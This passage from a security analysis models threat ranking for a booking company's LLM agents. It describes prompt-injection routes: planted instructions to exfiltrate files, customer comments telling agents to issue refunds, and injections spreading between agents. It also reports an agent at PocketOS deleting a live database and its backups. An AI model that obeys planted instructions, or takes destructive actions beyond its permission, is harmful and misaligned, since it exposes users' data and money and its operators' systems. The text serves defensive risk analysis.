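Even a dangerous route through the code may not be enough for an attack. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studies skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. An attacker types the input to ordinary software directly, but with a skill the attacker controls only some of the text that the agent reads, and the agent writes the command. The paper therefore calls a dangerous route "necessary but not sufficient", and counts a skill as exploited only if the attacker's text leads the agent to issue a command that runs the attacker's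 code.

### From access to a high ranking

Someone at the booking company might argue that the shared refund tool belongs at the top of the list:

1. Every agent can call the refund tool.
2. An attacker can hijack any agent.
3. Attackers find whatever path exists.
4. So the theft of refunds through hijacked agents is a highly likely threat.

The company can check the first premise in its settings, but a permission listed there doesn't always work in practice. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers to find those that could perform one of the three steps in a data theft: reading outside content, reading private data, or sending data out. An analysis of what each tool was meant to do flagged 5,666 as potentially risky. When the researchers ran the tools and checked the results, they confirmed 1,062, fewer than one in five of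 those flagged.

A list of permissions can also miss some of the ways an agent can act. One tool in that study runs any command it receives, so it can fetch a web page, open a private file and send the file to a stranger. If the coding agent has a tool like this and can read a file containing the payment system's password, it may be able to issue refunds even without the refund tool. The company should test what each agent can do, not just read the settings.

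*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the second premise. It describes a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, but the success rate was 17 times as high for Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) as for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%).

The participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as real-world frequencies. But the participants' task was in one way harder than cheating the booking company, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. A dishonest customer doesn't need the support agent's reply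 to hide anything, because the customer is the one reading it.

The second premise also ignores exposure. The reporting agent may be easy to hijack, but no outsider writes to it directly. An attack could still reach it indirectly if the support agent saves customers' comments in the database that the reporting agent reads. A customer could write a comment telling any AI system to refund a certain booking, without knowing that the reporting agent exists. The company should check whether comments can reach the reporting agent this way before it sets that agent's attempt rate to zero.

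The third premise is the weakest, since attackers leave many workable paths alone when the reward is too small. They also can't see the company's permissions, but they don't need to in the attack that Zhao and colleagues describe. The planted text is an instruction for whatever agent reads it to open a private file and email the contents. This works wherever an agent has file and email tools, and it worked with nine of the ten tool combinations the researchers tried.

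Unlike file readers and email tools, however, a refund tool that needs a valid booking number is uncommon, so someone who wanted refunds would probably have to experiment. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and suggests that defenders watch for failed tool calls as an early sign. A refund request from the research agent would be especially suspicious because that agent never has a reason to make one.

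Even if all three premises were true, they would apply equally to customers, web-page authors and package authors. The argument therefore gives every adversary the same rank, and the company can't use it to choose between them. The premises would also apply to every other tool that all five agents share, including a harmless one that looks up opening hours.

### The refund tool in numbers

The company can include access in its estimate by adding one factor to the effect rate:

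tool's effect rate = sum, over all threat sources and agents, of (attempt rate × success probability × r)

Here r is 1 if the agent can call the tool and 0 if it can't. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to trim agents' permissions, also represents access as a row of ones and zeros, one per tool. Access determines which terms are included in the sum but doesn't affect their size.

The rates below are invented. For simplicity, each agent has one main adversary.

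| Agent | Main adversary | Attempts a year | Success probability | r | False refunds a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Dishonest customer | 200 | 0.5% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Research | Web-page author | 50 | 0.2% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Billing | Someone posing as a supplier | 10 | 1% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Coding | Author of a malicious package | 4 | 5% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Reporting | None | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 264 | | | 1.4 |

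The support agent's figures are lower than in the earlier example with 600 hostile emails because we assume the company has since improved its spam filter and payment checks. The research agent's 50 attempts are about what it would meet if it reread, once a week, a single page with a hidden refund instruction. The web scans suggest the company would be unlucky if its agent came across even one such page.

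With 1.4 false refunds expected a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−1.4), or 75%. If only the billing agent had the tool, r would be 0 for the other four agents. The expected number would fall to 0.1 a year, and the chance of at least one to about 10%.

The permission does not affect the order of the adversaries, because r is 1 in every row. The customer ranks first because there are so many attempts through the support agent. The package author ranks second, with only four attempts but the highest success probability.

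Removing the permission from the four agents that don't need it prevents 1.3 of the 1.4 expected refunds, or 93%. A model that was twice as good at resisting attacks would prevent only half of them. The company also doesn't need accurate rates to benefit. If customers actually made 2,000 attempts a year, expected refunds would be 10.4 with the tool available to every agent, but still 0.1 with it restricted to billing, provided the other agents had no other way to get a refund paid.

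The rates do matter if the company can't make all the changes at once. Taking the tool from the support agent prevents one false refund a year, while taking it from the research agent prevents one every ten years. On these figures, taking it from the reporting agent prevents none.

Ordinary agent error could change that last result. Suppose the reporting agent carries out 2,000 tasks a year and mistakenly issues a refund in one of every 10,000, which is another invented rate. That would add 0.2 false refunds a year, as many as the package author causes, even though no adversary reaches this agent. This seems the best reason to take the tool away from it.

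An unused permission would be more dangerous if agents tended to choose powerful tools unnecessarily. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests eleven models for this tendency. Every tool offered can complete the task, so a model never needs to choose a more privileged one. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) examines whether labelling each tool with its privilege level changes the choice. A model could still choose an over-privileged tool despite its label, but not if the tool were removed.

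The company could instead put a better check inside the payment system. A check that stopped 90% of false refunds from every agent would reduce the total from 1.4 to 0.14, almost as much as restricting the tool would. It would also protect the billing agent, which has to keep its access. With both measures, the total would be 0.01.

Removing one tool still leaves the others open to misuse. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested attacks on agents that manage computer networks. Without defences, the agent took an unsafe action in 198 of 240 attacks. It chose a tool that makes high-impact changes in 186 of these, and one that reads sensitive information in the other 12. A safety instruction in the prompt reduced the unsafe changes to 50. A fixed list of permitted tools turned many of the attempted changes into low-risk reads, but the agent could still read the sensitive information. Similarly, removing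 the refund tool wouldn't stop the support agent from revealing a traveller's itinerary.

### Access through another agent

An agent has direct access to a tool if it can call the tool itself, and indirect access if it can only get another agent to call it. *PRISM* assumes that no manipulation can make an agent call a tool it hasn't been granted. That may be true of direct calls, but a manipulated agent might still ask another agent to call the tool.

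*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with two agents on a phone. The user asks the first agent to read out a new text message. That agent reads the message and forwards a request to the second agent, which manages the phone's settings. The second agent then tries to uninstall an app, though the first agent never had permission to uninstall anything.

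The booking company would create a route like this on purpose. Without the refund tool, the support agent has to pass genuine refund requests to the billing agent, and it will pass on some false ones too. If a tenth of the attacks that used to get a refund directly now get one through billing, that adds 1.0 × 10%, or 0.1 false refunds a year. The total with restricted access is then 0.2 a year instead of 0.1, and the chance of at least one false refund in a year is 18%.

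The clearer way to record this is to leave r at 0 for the support agent and add a separate row for the path from the customer through support to billing. Setting r to 0.1 would mix a probability with a permission, and the company may want to change one without the other.

This path also makes the total depend on the customers' attempt rate again. If customers made 2,000 attempts a year, the restricted total would be 1.1, not 0.1. That is still far below 10.4, but the company can no longer ignore an error in its estimate of the attempt rate. If the billing agent paid everything that support forwarded, taking the tool away from support would achieve nothing.

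Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested how far an attack travels along such a chain. In their system, a supervisor passes a task to a researcher agent, which retrieves a document. A validator agent then approves or rejects the task, and an executor carries out approved tasks on a database of emails. They used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe.

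In one attack, the retrieved document contained a forged statement that the task already had approval. The validator rejected every unsafe task, so none reached the database even without further protection. In the other attack, the researchers simulated a poisoned shared memory by replacing the validator with a routine that always approved, and every unsafe task went through. When they made the executor check each action against a written policy, no unsafe task went through, even though the routine still approved everything.

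The 100% success rate in the unprotected system is a result of the design, since the fake validator couldn't refuse. The more useful finding is that the policy check still worked after the agent before it had failed completely. Safin and colleagues also gave the attacker the secret key that the system used to sign approvals. Signatures alone then stopped none of the unsafe actions, and only the policy check prevented them. Proving that a request came from the support agent doesn't show that the booking company owes the customer money, so the payment system should look up the booking itself.

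However, the validator also blocked about half of the safe tasks when documents contained forged approvals. An extra model call that removed the forged statements reduced this to 7%. An overly strict billing agent could similarly delay refunds to honest customers.

When agents can all send messages to one another, the number of paths between them grows quickly. With five agents, there are 16 routes from support to billing that don't pass through the same agent twice. If each handover works a tenth of the time and the handovers are independent, the 15 longer routes together add only about 0.04 false refunds a year to the 0.1 from the direct message, so most of the risk comes from the direct message.

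This reassurance depends on each agent resisting independently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "prompt infection", in which planted instructions make each agent pass them on to the next. Instructions that spread this way don't become 90% less effective at each step. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording messages, goal changes and tool calls in a graph, so that an auditor investigating such a case can trace an action back to the message that started it.

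### One attack that works on every agent

If the booking company's agents all run on one model, a text that fools one of them may fool the others. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this "monoculture collapse" and warns that agreement between such agents can be mistaken for reliability.

Some attacks transfer between tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition in which most attacks suited one model and goal, but some worked widely. One injection caused violations in 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 behaviours and several model families. Participants could copy what had worked elsewhere, so the results may overstate how well attacks transfer.

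The sum treats the success probabilities as fixed, so it leaves out years in which they all rise together. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance each year that a new text starts to circulate and gets a refund in 15% of attempts, whichever agent it reaches. In such a year, 264 attempts would cause about 40 false refunds. The average over all years would be 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 40, or about 5.3 a year, compared with the 1.4 a company would expect if it based its estimate on ordinary years.

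Restricting the tool helps even more in this case. With only ten attempts reaching the billing agent, a bad year would have 1.5 false refunds instead of 40, not counting those that arrive through other agents. The average would be 0.24 a year.

The company could also run its agents on models from different developers, but how much this would help is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they process information in similar ways. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) suggests one reason: developers often train smaller models on the output of larger ones, which can pass on the larger models' defects.

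*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. But those errors came from trading on misleading information, a different task from resisting a refund request. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen and on none of the closed models they tested. A second model would therefore stop some attacks, but the company shouldn't multiply an attack's probabilities of success against each model as if they were independent.

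Insurers worry about the same problem on a larger scale. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that three developers supply 80% of the foundation model market, so a flaw in one developer's model could affect many insured companies at once. The booking company can't do much about that concentration, but it can avoid giving the same model five ways to pay refunds.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

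So far, limiting access has looked like a good way to reduce harm, though access has looked like a poor basis for ranking adversaries. Some security specialists would go further and, with good reason, design around access first, without waiting for estimates of likelihood.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
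- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send information out

When an agent's tools let it read untrusted content, access private data and send data out, an attacker can put an instruction in that content to steal the data. Each tool may be harmless by itself, so a company that approves its tools one at a time can create this combination without noticing. In EchoLeak, the untrusted content was an email, and the data left through a link.

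Willison argues that no filter can cover the endless ways of phrasing a malicious instruction. He is unimpressed by vendors who claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually with a structural change that closed the route through which the data left but made the model no harder to fool.

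Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule that covers harmful actions as well as data theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web (A) and knows the user's private details (B). Meta therefore limits C by asking the user to confirm every reservation or payment and by stopping the assistant from visiting web addresses it has constructed itself.

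The rule shows something about the refund tool that the sum doesn't. The tool is a sensitive system and also a way to change something, so any agent that holds it has B and C at once. Such an agent can't read a stranger's text without breaking the rule. Here is how the booking company would score, assuming that support can look up bookings and email customers, and that the coding agent can change the company's code:

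| Agent | With the refund tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Support | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Research | A, B, C | A, C |
| Billing | A, B, C | Needs the tool |
| Coding | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Reporting | B, C | B |

David C, who doubts that anyone will fully prevent prompt injection, also wants designers to rely on ordinary code that limits an agent's actions. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He adds that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. If attacks on agents follow the same course, today's low attack counts could precede a sharp rise, and a company that waited to see a high attempt rate in its own records would act too late.

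According to ReversingLabs, the main advice in OWASP's 2026 list is to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to make sure that nothing critical breaks when someone fools it. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth adds that permissions can be deterministic even though the model isn't.

A survey by Teleport (2026), which sells access controls, is consistent with the case for restricting AI systems' access. Teleport interviewed 205 security and platform leaders, and 70% said that their AI had more access than a person in the same job would get. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems had incidents, compared with 17% of those that gave their systems only the access they needed. The survey can't show how many incidents the restriction prevented, because organisations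 that are careful with permissions are probably careful in other ways too, and somebody who has just had an incident is more likely to decide that the permissions were too broad.

### When nearly everything is reachable

The main objection to starting with structure is that a useful deployment contains too many possible paths. The table above suggests this, because three of the five agents still break the Rule of Two after the company has removed every unnecessary refund permission. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that agents in large organisations often have all three of Willison's capabilities.

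Even a careful user can create this risk. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and the customer support system, all for daily work. An attacker who plants text in any one of these systems can lead the agent to leak data from all of them.

Agents are also gaining more tools that change something, as opposed to reading or analysing. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, mapped 177,436 public tools for the UK's AI Security Institute and found that such tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures don't show how often agents called the tools. Tools that let an agent control a whole computer or browser caused much of the rise, and a single tool of that kind lets an agent act in ways that nobody has listed.

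The number of possible paths for data theft grows quickly when an agent can combine tools from different servers. Only two of the 1,360 servers provided all three steps of a data theft on their own. But Zhao and colleagues confirmed 487 tools that could read outside content, 406 that could read private data and 190 that could send data out, which makes about 38 million combinations of one tool of each kind. No company would install them all, but even an agent with five, four and three tools of these kinds has 60 possible paths. A company that treated each path as a likely threat would again have far more threats than it could deal with.

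Defenders of the structural approach can fairly answer that a design rule doesn't require a ranking. Removing one of the three tools that send data out closes 20 of the 60 paths, however likely each one is. Meta also acknowledges that its rule supplements the principle of least privilege and doesn't protect against agents' own mistakes.

Restricting an agent's access makes it less useful when it needs that access to do its job. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that limiting agents' freedom also limits their ability to find and repair their own faults. This may be true of a coding agent that fixes bugs, but the research agent probably doesn't need a refund tool to repair its faults.

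The booking company can therefore remove the four unused permissions immediately, without estimating anything, because it gives up nothing useful. Decisions about access that the agents need are harder. The support, billing and coding agents all require supervision under the Rule of Two, but the company may have enough staff to review the actions of only one. The rule doesn't rank the three, so the company has to choose by estimating who is likely to attack each agent, how often those attacks would succeed and what the company would lose.

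## Working out a ranking from start to finish

The booking company has listed seven threat sources and can estimate how often each one causes an effect. To compare them fully, it also needs the average loss per effect. The table below gives invented figures for both, before the company removes any permissions. These figures cover every kind of effect, so they replace the earlier ones that covered only refunds.

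| Threat source | Typical effect | Effects a year | Loss per effect | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent error | A wrong payment or a spoiled booking | 5 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Dishonest customer | A refund for an expensive trip | 1.0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Author of a malicious package | Bad code in the booking system | 0.2 | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| Web-page author | Rooms booked at an unsuitable hotel | 0.1 | $2,000 | $200 |
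| Supplier, or someone posing as one | Payment of a false invoice | 0.1 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Employee | Theft or damage from the inside | 0.03 | $500,000 | $15,000 |
| State-backed group | Theft of travellers' records | 0.005 | $5,000,000 | $25,000 |

Many of the losses would have to come from staff estimates. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, a NIST guide, describe a three-point estimate. An expert gives a best case, a most likely case and a worst case, and the most likely case counts four times:

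average loss = (best + 4 × most likely + worst) ÷ 6

If an engineer estimates that a malicious package would cost $20,000 at best, $100,000 most likely and $480,000 at worst, the weighted average is $150,000. Equal weights would raise the average to $200,000 and the expected loss from the package author to $40,000.

### Three orders from the same figures

| Place | By effect rate | By severity | By expected loss |
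|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent error | State-backed group | Package author |
| 2 | Customer | Employee | State-backed group |
| 3 | Package author | Package author | Employee |
| 4 | Web-page author (tied) | Supplier | Agent error |
| 5 | Supplier (tied) | Customer (tied) | Customer (tied) |
| 6 | Employee | Web-page author (tied) | Supplier (tied) |
| 7 | State-backed group | Agent error | Web-page author |

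Agent error comes first by effect rate and last by severity, and the state-backed group does the reverse.

Which order to use depends on the decision. A support manager who wants to know what staff will deal with next month should look at the effect rate. Someone setting the security budget should look at expected loss. Someone checking which sources could close the business should look at severity. The company has $600,000 in reserve, so it could barely survive a $500,000 theft by an employee, but not a $5 million loss.

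Ranking by expected loss can be hard to defend inside a company. The package author, the state-backed group and the employee rank highest, but together they cause an average of 0.235 effects a year, so in about 79% of years they cause none. All the losses in those years come from the other four sources, and a manager may well ask why the money was spent on the top three.

### How far one guess can move a rank

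The state-backed group's rate is the least reliable number in the table. A rate of 0.005 a year means once in 200 years, and the company has no records that could support it. If the true rate is ten times lower, the expected loss is $2,500 and the group falls to fourth place. If it is ten times higher, the loss is $250,000 and the group is first by a wide margin.

The group ranks second only if its rate is between 0.003 and 0.006 a year (once in 333 years to once in 167), and nobody can estimate the rate of such a rare event that closely.

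Changing one input at a time to see how far the result moves is called sensitivity analysis. Quinn and colleagues recommend it as a way to decide where analysts should put their effort. Here the company varies each rate by an amount that reflects the evidence behind it:

| Rate varied | Evidence | Range (effects a year) | Expected loss a year | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed group | Guesswork | 0.0005 to 0.05 | $2,500 to $250,000 | 4th to 1st |
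| Employee | A few cases at similar companies | 0.01 to 0.09 | $5,000 to $45,000 | Joint 3rd to 1st |
| Package author | Reports from a package registry | 0.067 to 0.6 | $10,000 to $90,000 | 3rd to 1st |
| Customer | A sample of emails | 0.5 to 2 | $1,000 to $4,000 | 6th to 5th |
| Agent error | The agents' logs | 4 to 6 | $4,000 to $6,000 | 4th |

Any of the top three could be first, so the company knows roughly which sources belong near the top but not their order. Agent error stays fourth throughout its range.

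A number that matters a lot isn't always worth more research. If the state-backed group's rate were 0.05 a year, the chance of ten years without an effect would be 61%. At 0.0005 a year, it would be 99.5%. Seeing no effect for ten years would therefore do little to distinguish the two rates. The company would probably learn more by spending a day asking registries about malicious packages.

Uncertainty can also move a source up the list. Suppose the company's estimate of the group's rate follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.005, and the company is 90% sure the rate lies between 0.0005 and 0.05. The average rate is then about 0.013, and the expected loss is about $67,000. The same calculation for the package author, whose range is narrower, gives about $37,500. The group now ranks first, largely because the company knows so little about it. That may be a good reason to buy insurance,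 but it doesn't mean the group is likely to attack.

The group's rank also depends on whose losses are counted. The $5 million includes harm to the travellers. If the company were worth $2 million and counted only its own potential losses, the expected loss from the group would be $10,000, and the group would rank third.

### Ranges, bands and loss floors

When a rank is based on a guess, the company should make that clear, most simply by reporting the range beside the rank, as in "second, but anywhere from first to fourth".

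The range has to reflect the uncertainty in every input. In an example from a guide by Quinn and colleagues, security leaders put the chance of an attack on a payroll system at 50% to 70%, and the cost at $1.7 million to $2.4 million. The guide suggests presenting the exposure as $1.02 million to $1.44 million, but this varies only the cost and holds the chance at 60%. Varying both gives $0.85 million to $1.68 million, a range about twice as wide.

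Another remedy is to group sources into bands. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses three. High-priority threats, which are likely and severe, determine the main defences. Medium-priority threats need monitoring, but an organisation may accept them if a control would cost more than the reduction in risk is worth. For low-priority threats, ordinary security hygiene is enough.

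The booking company would struggle with these definitions. Its frequent sources are cheap and its expensive ones are rare, so hardly anything would count as high priority. Bands of expected loss suit it better:

- Above $10,000 a year: package author, state-backed group, employee
- $1,000 to $10,000 a year: agent error, customer, supplier
- Below $1,000 a year: web-page author

Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, shows how bands can reverse an order. An assessor rates two biological agents from 1 to 6 on three factors, then converts the ratings to low (1 or 2), medium (3 or 4) and high (5 or 6). Agent A has ratings of 3, 3 and 6, which become medium, medium and high. Agent B has three 4s, which all become medium. A looks worse, but if the factors multiply, A scores 54 and B scores 64. (Rozell prints 36 for A, apparently a slip that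 doesn't affect the point.)

The reversal happens because the assessor converts the ratings to bands before combining them. The booking company avoids it by multiplying first and sorting the results into bands afterwards.

Rozell also advises against giving two risks the same label if the assessor believes that one is larger. The company's top band follows this advice, because the company can't say which of the three sources is worst. The middle band follows it less closely, because agent error and customers share a label even though the company has good evidence that agent error costs $5,000 a year and customers probably cost less.

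The company could instead set a loss floor and count only effects that cost more than that amount. Suppose the floor is $10,000 and, for now, that every effect costs exactly its source's average. The four sources that remain, in order of effect rate, are the package author (0.2), supplier (0.1), employee (0.03) and state-backed group (0.005).

A wrong guess changes this order less. The state-backed group stays fourth if its rate is ten times lower than estimated, and moves up one place if it is ten times higher. The company also only needs to know that the theft of records would cost more than $10,000, not whether it would cost $2 million or $5 million.

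However, a floor of $100,000 would remove the supplier from the ranking, and a floor of $1 million would leave only the state-backed group. The company should therefore choose the floor before it sees the ranking and base it on something outside the table, such as the largest loss it could pay from a month's profit.

A floor can also exclude small losses that add up. Quinn and colleagues point out that a moderate event every week may be a higher risk over time than a rare major one. Weekly agent errors would cost $52,000 a year, more than any source in the table, but no single error would reach the floor. The company can guard against this by restoring any source whose small effects total more than $10,000 a year.

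The floor has to apply to individual effects, because an average can hide a single disastrous one. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. When credentials for a routine task didn't match, the agent deleted the company's live database and the backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation.

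At the booking company, an average of $1,000 per error could come from 499 errors at about $600 each and one at $200,000. With five errors a year, the company should expect a $200,000 error about once in 100 years. Agent error would then belong on the list above the floor, at 0.01 effects a year, between the employee and the state-backed group.

### The order of repairs

The company can't simply work through its adversaries in ranked order. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) write in *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, another guide in the same NIST series, that priority is "not necessarily a reflection of the chronological order" of the work. They also mention quick wins as a reason to move something up the list, because they build a team's confidence.

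To put its repairs in order, the company has to estimate what each one would cost and how much expected loss it would prevent. These figures are invented too:

| Repair | Cost in the first year | Expected loss prevented in that year | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the refund tool from the four agents that don't need it | $500 | $2,500 | $5.00 |
| Let the coding agent install only approved packages | $10,000 | $18,000 | $1.80 |
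| Run the coding agent in a sandbox | $10,000 | $15,000 | $1.50 |
| Have a second person approve changes to agents' settings | $7,500 | $9,000 | $1.20 |
| Give staff hardware keys (physical devices for logging in) | $12,500 | $12,500 | $1.00 |

Removing the refund tool comes first, although none of the three sources of loss it addresses ranks high by expected loss. It is worthwhile because it costs almost nothing and prevents $1,400 of loss from customers (joint fifth), $1,000 from agent error (fourth) and $100 from web-page authors (last).

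The hardware keys could be the worst buy in the table or the best, because the state-backed group's rate is so uncertain. They protect against stolen staff accounts, and in the table they are assumed to halve the group's rate. Across the range for that rate, they could save from $1,250 to $125,000 a year.

Suppose the company has $20,500 to spend. Quinn and colleagues describe a method called "fiscal optimization", which ranks risks by impact and pays for responses in that order until the money runs out. Applied to this list of repairs, the same approach would buy the first three. Added separately, their savings come to $35,500, but two of the repairs protect against the package author, and their combined $33,000 is more than the $30,000 expected loss from that adversary. If the list of approved packages stops 60% of those losses and the sandbox stops half of the remainder, the two together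 save $24,000, which brings the savings from all three repairs to $26,500.

The company would do better to skip the sandbox and have a second person approve changes to settings. That set of repairs saves $29,500 and costs $18,000.

*What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) makes the related argument that working down a priority list doesn't achieve the greatest benefit for the money when the benefits of different repairs are uncertain but correlated. For example, both package repairs would be largely wasted if malicious packages are much rarer than the company thinks. Cox recommends choosing repairs together, as a portfolio. Five repairs can form only 32 sets, so the booking company could compare them all in a spreadsheet.

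Some repairs, by contrast, work only in combination. In Van hamme and colleagues' customer-data case, the developer had to close every route out before the risk score fell. Scoring each control separately would have put all of them near the bottom of the list.

The NIST guide calls its various methods equally valid, but a list that ignores overlap seems less valid than the others. The guide does leave room for judgement, noting that a newly discovered risk can affect a company's valuation before a merger. If the booking company were looking for a buyer, it might deal with the theft of customer records before risks with higher expected losses.

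How often an effect occurs should also influence the choice of fix. Microsoft, which ranks by impact, advises using automated controls for frequent failures and says rare but severe ones may rely on human review. The booking company could have software compare every payment with the original invoice, since agents make several errors a year. For the theft of travellers' records, it could decide in advance who would investigate and who would warn the travellers. Microsoft wants a response plan for every threat, including unlikely ones. For the web-page author, the plan could be to accept a loss of $200 a year and check the figure occasionally.

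### Does early ranking hide threats?

Adam Shostack, who once worked on improving threat modelling at Microsoft, worries about people who want to focus on high-priority threats straight away. *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, gives three reasons. People may prioritise whatever comes to mind first. They may stop searching once they have found a few serious threats or the budget for fixes seems fully committed. They may also misjudge a threat's likelihood or impact, set the threat aside and never look at it again.

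The post gives the example of language model security, where much of the academic work has concerned model theft. Theft matters to the companies that create models, but perhaps less to the public than a model that helps somebody plan a mass shooting.

Shostack recommends first asking "what can go wrong?", using a structured method, and prioritising only when deciding how to respond. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2011) had argued that threat modelling should produce an unranked list of bugs, because developers know what to do with bugs and will rank them later anyway. If security experts put their judgement of probability into the threat model, they may not be present for that later ranking.

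The 2011 post responded to Wendy Nather, who thought that no threat model was complete without probability. She saw threat modelling as part of design, before there is any code to have bugs. Her point applies well to agents, because giving all five a refund tool is a design choice. The best time to ask how likely each agent is to misuse the tool is before the company grants the permission.

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) provides some evidence on whether ranking early helps. In this case study with industry experts, one team considered risk from the start and another left it until the end. The first team found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. The second team found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The study found no difference in how productively or how soon the teams discovered high-priority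 threats.

This partly answers Shostack, because the first team considered risk early and still found serious threats. But that team also covered minor threats less thoroughly, and his concern is that some threats people call minor are actually serious. Only one team used each technique, so the difference could also be due to the people on each team.

The booking company has followed most of Shostack's advice, since it listed its assets and threat sources before estimating any rates. It dropped competitors early, but it recorded the reason and can check it again. His objection applies more strongly to the individual rows. In the customer row, the company assumed that customers want refunds. Someone looking for a former partner could pose as a customer and ask the support agent for that person's itinerary, and the $2,000 figure would not reflect that harm. The company should list several effects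 for each source before it estimates an average loss.

Quinn and colleagues warn that if an organisation waits for an exhaustive list of risks, some of them will occur before the list is finished. If it starts with only a few, it will have to recalculate their importance every time somebody adds another. They suggest making obvious fixes, such as changing default passwords, while the search continues.

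The company can also test its ranking. Shostack + Friends Blog suggests measuring whether different people rank threats the same way and whether one person gives the same answers over time. Two managers could rank the seven sources separately, then again a month later. If one puts the state-backed group second and the other puts it sixth, the company should report the disagreement rather than average the two ranks. Agreement wouldn't prove the managers right, since both may have read the same news. Later events are also an imperfect check, because a good defence may stop the sources the managers ranked highest.

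### Events that should reopen the ranking

NIST (2012) includes maintaining a risk assessment among its steps, along with identifying factors to monitor continually. For the booking company, five kinds of event should prompt a new look:

| Event | What it can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Possible attack paths and the loss per effect | The support agent gains a tool that issues gift cards |
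| A new source of input | Attempt rate | The reporting agent starts to read customers' comments |
| A model change | Success probability and error rate | All five agents move to a newer model |
| A published exploit | Attempt rate and success probability | Somebody posts a prompt that gets refunds from support agents |
| An incident | Any estimate that it contradicts | The billing agent pays a false invoice for $90,000 |

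The company doesn't have to redo everything each time. Van hamme and colleagues note that when a new attack technique appears, an attack tree shows which objectives and impacts it affects. The posted refund prompt would affect the customer row and perhaps the web-page author's, but the employee estimate could stay the same. A model change affects more rows, because every agent uses the model.

The sensitivity analysis shows how large a change has to be to alter the ranking. By expected loss, agent error overtakes the employee only above 15 errors a year. If a new model doubled the errors from five to ten a year, agent error would stay in fourth place, though the company would still want to know why the errors had doubled. Customers would overtake agent error if they caused more than 2.5 effects a year. The company can check its logs against these thresholds without recalculating the whole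 table.

An incident can change an estimate far more than a year without one can. Quinn and colleagues mention Bayesian analysis, a way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose the company considers three rates for the state-backed group equally likely: 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.05 effects a year. The average is 0.0185, and a year without an effect lowers it only to about 0.018. After a year with one effect, the highest rate has a probability of about 90%, and the average rises to about 0.045. At $5 million per effect, the expected loss would then be about $227,000 a year.

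The booking company should also raise its attempt rates for outsiders if break-ins by other organisations' agents become common. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's AI safety playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed, and the company could become such a victim if another organisation's agent broke into its systems.

The company's own fixes are another reason to revise the table. Suppose it removes the refund tool from the four agents, restricts the coding agent to approved packages and has a second person approve changes to settings. The package author's expected loss falls from $30,000 to $12,000 and the employee's from $15,000 to $6,000. The state-backed group now ranks first, although its expected loss is still $25,000.

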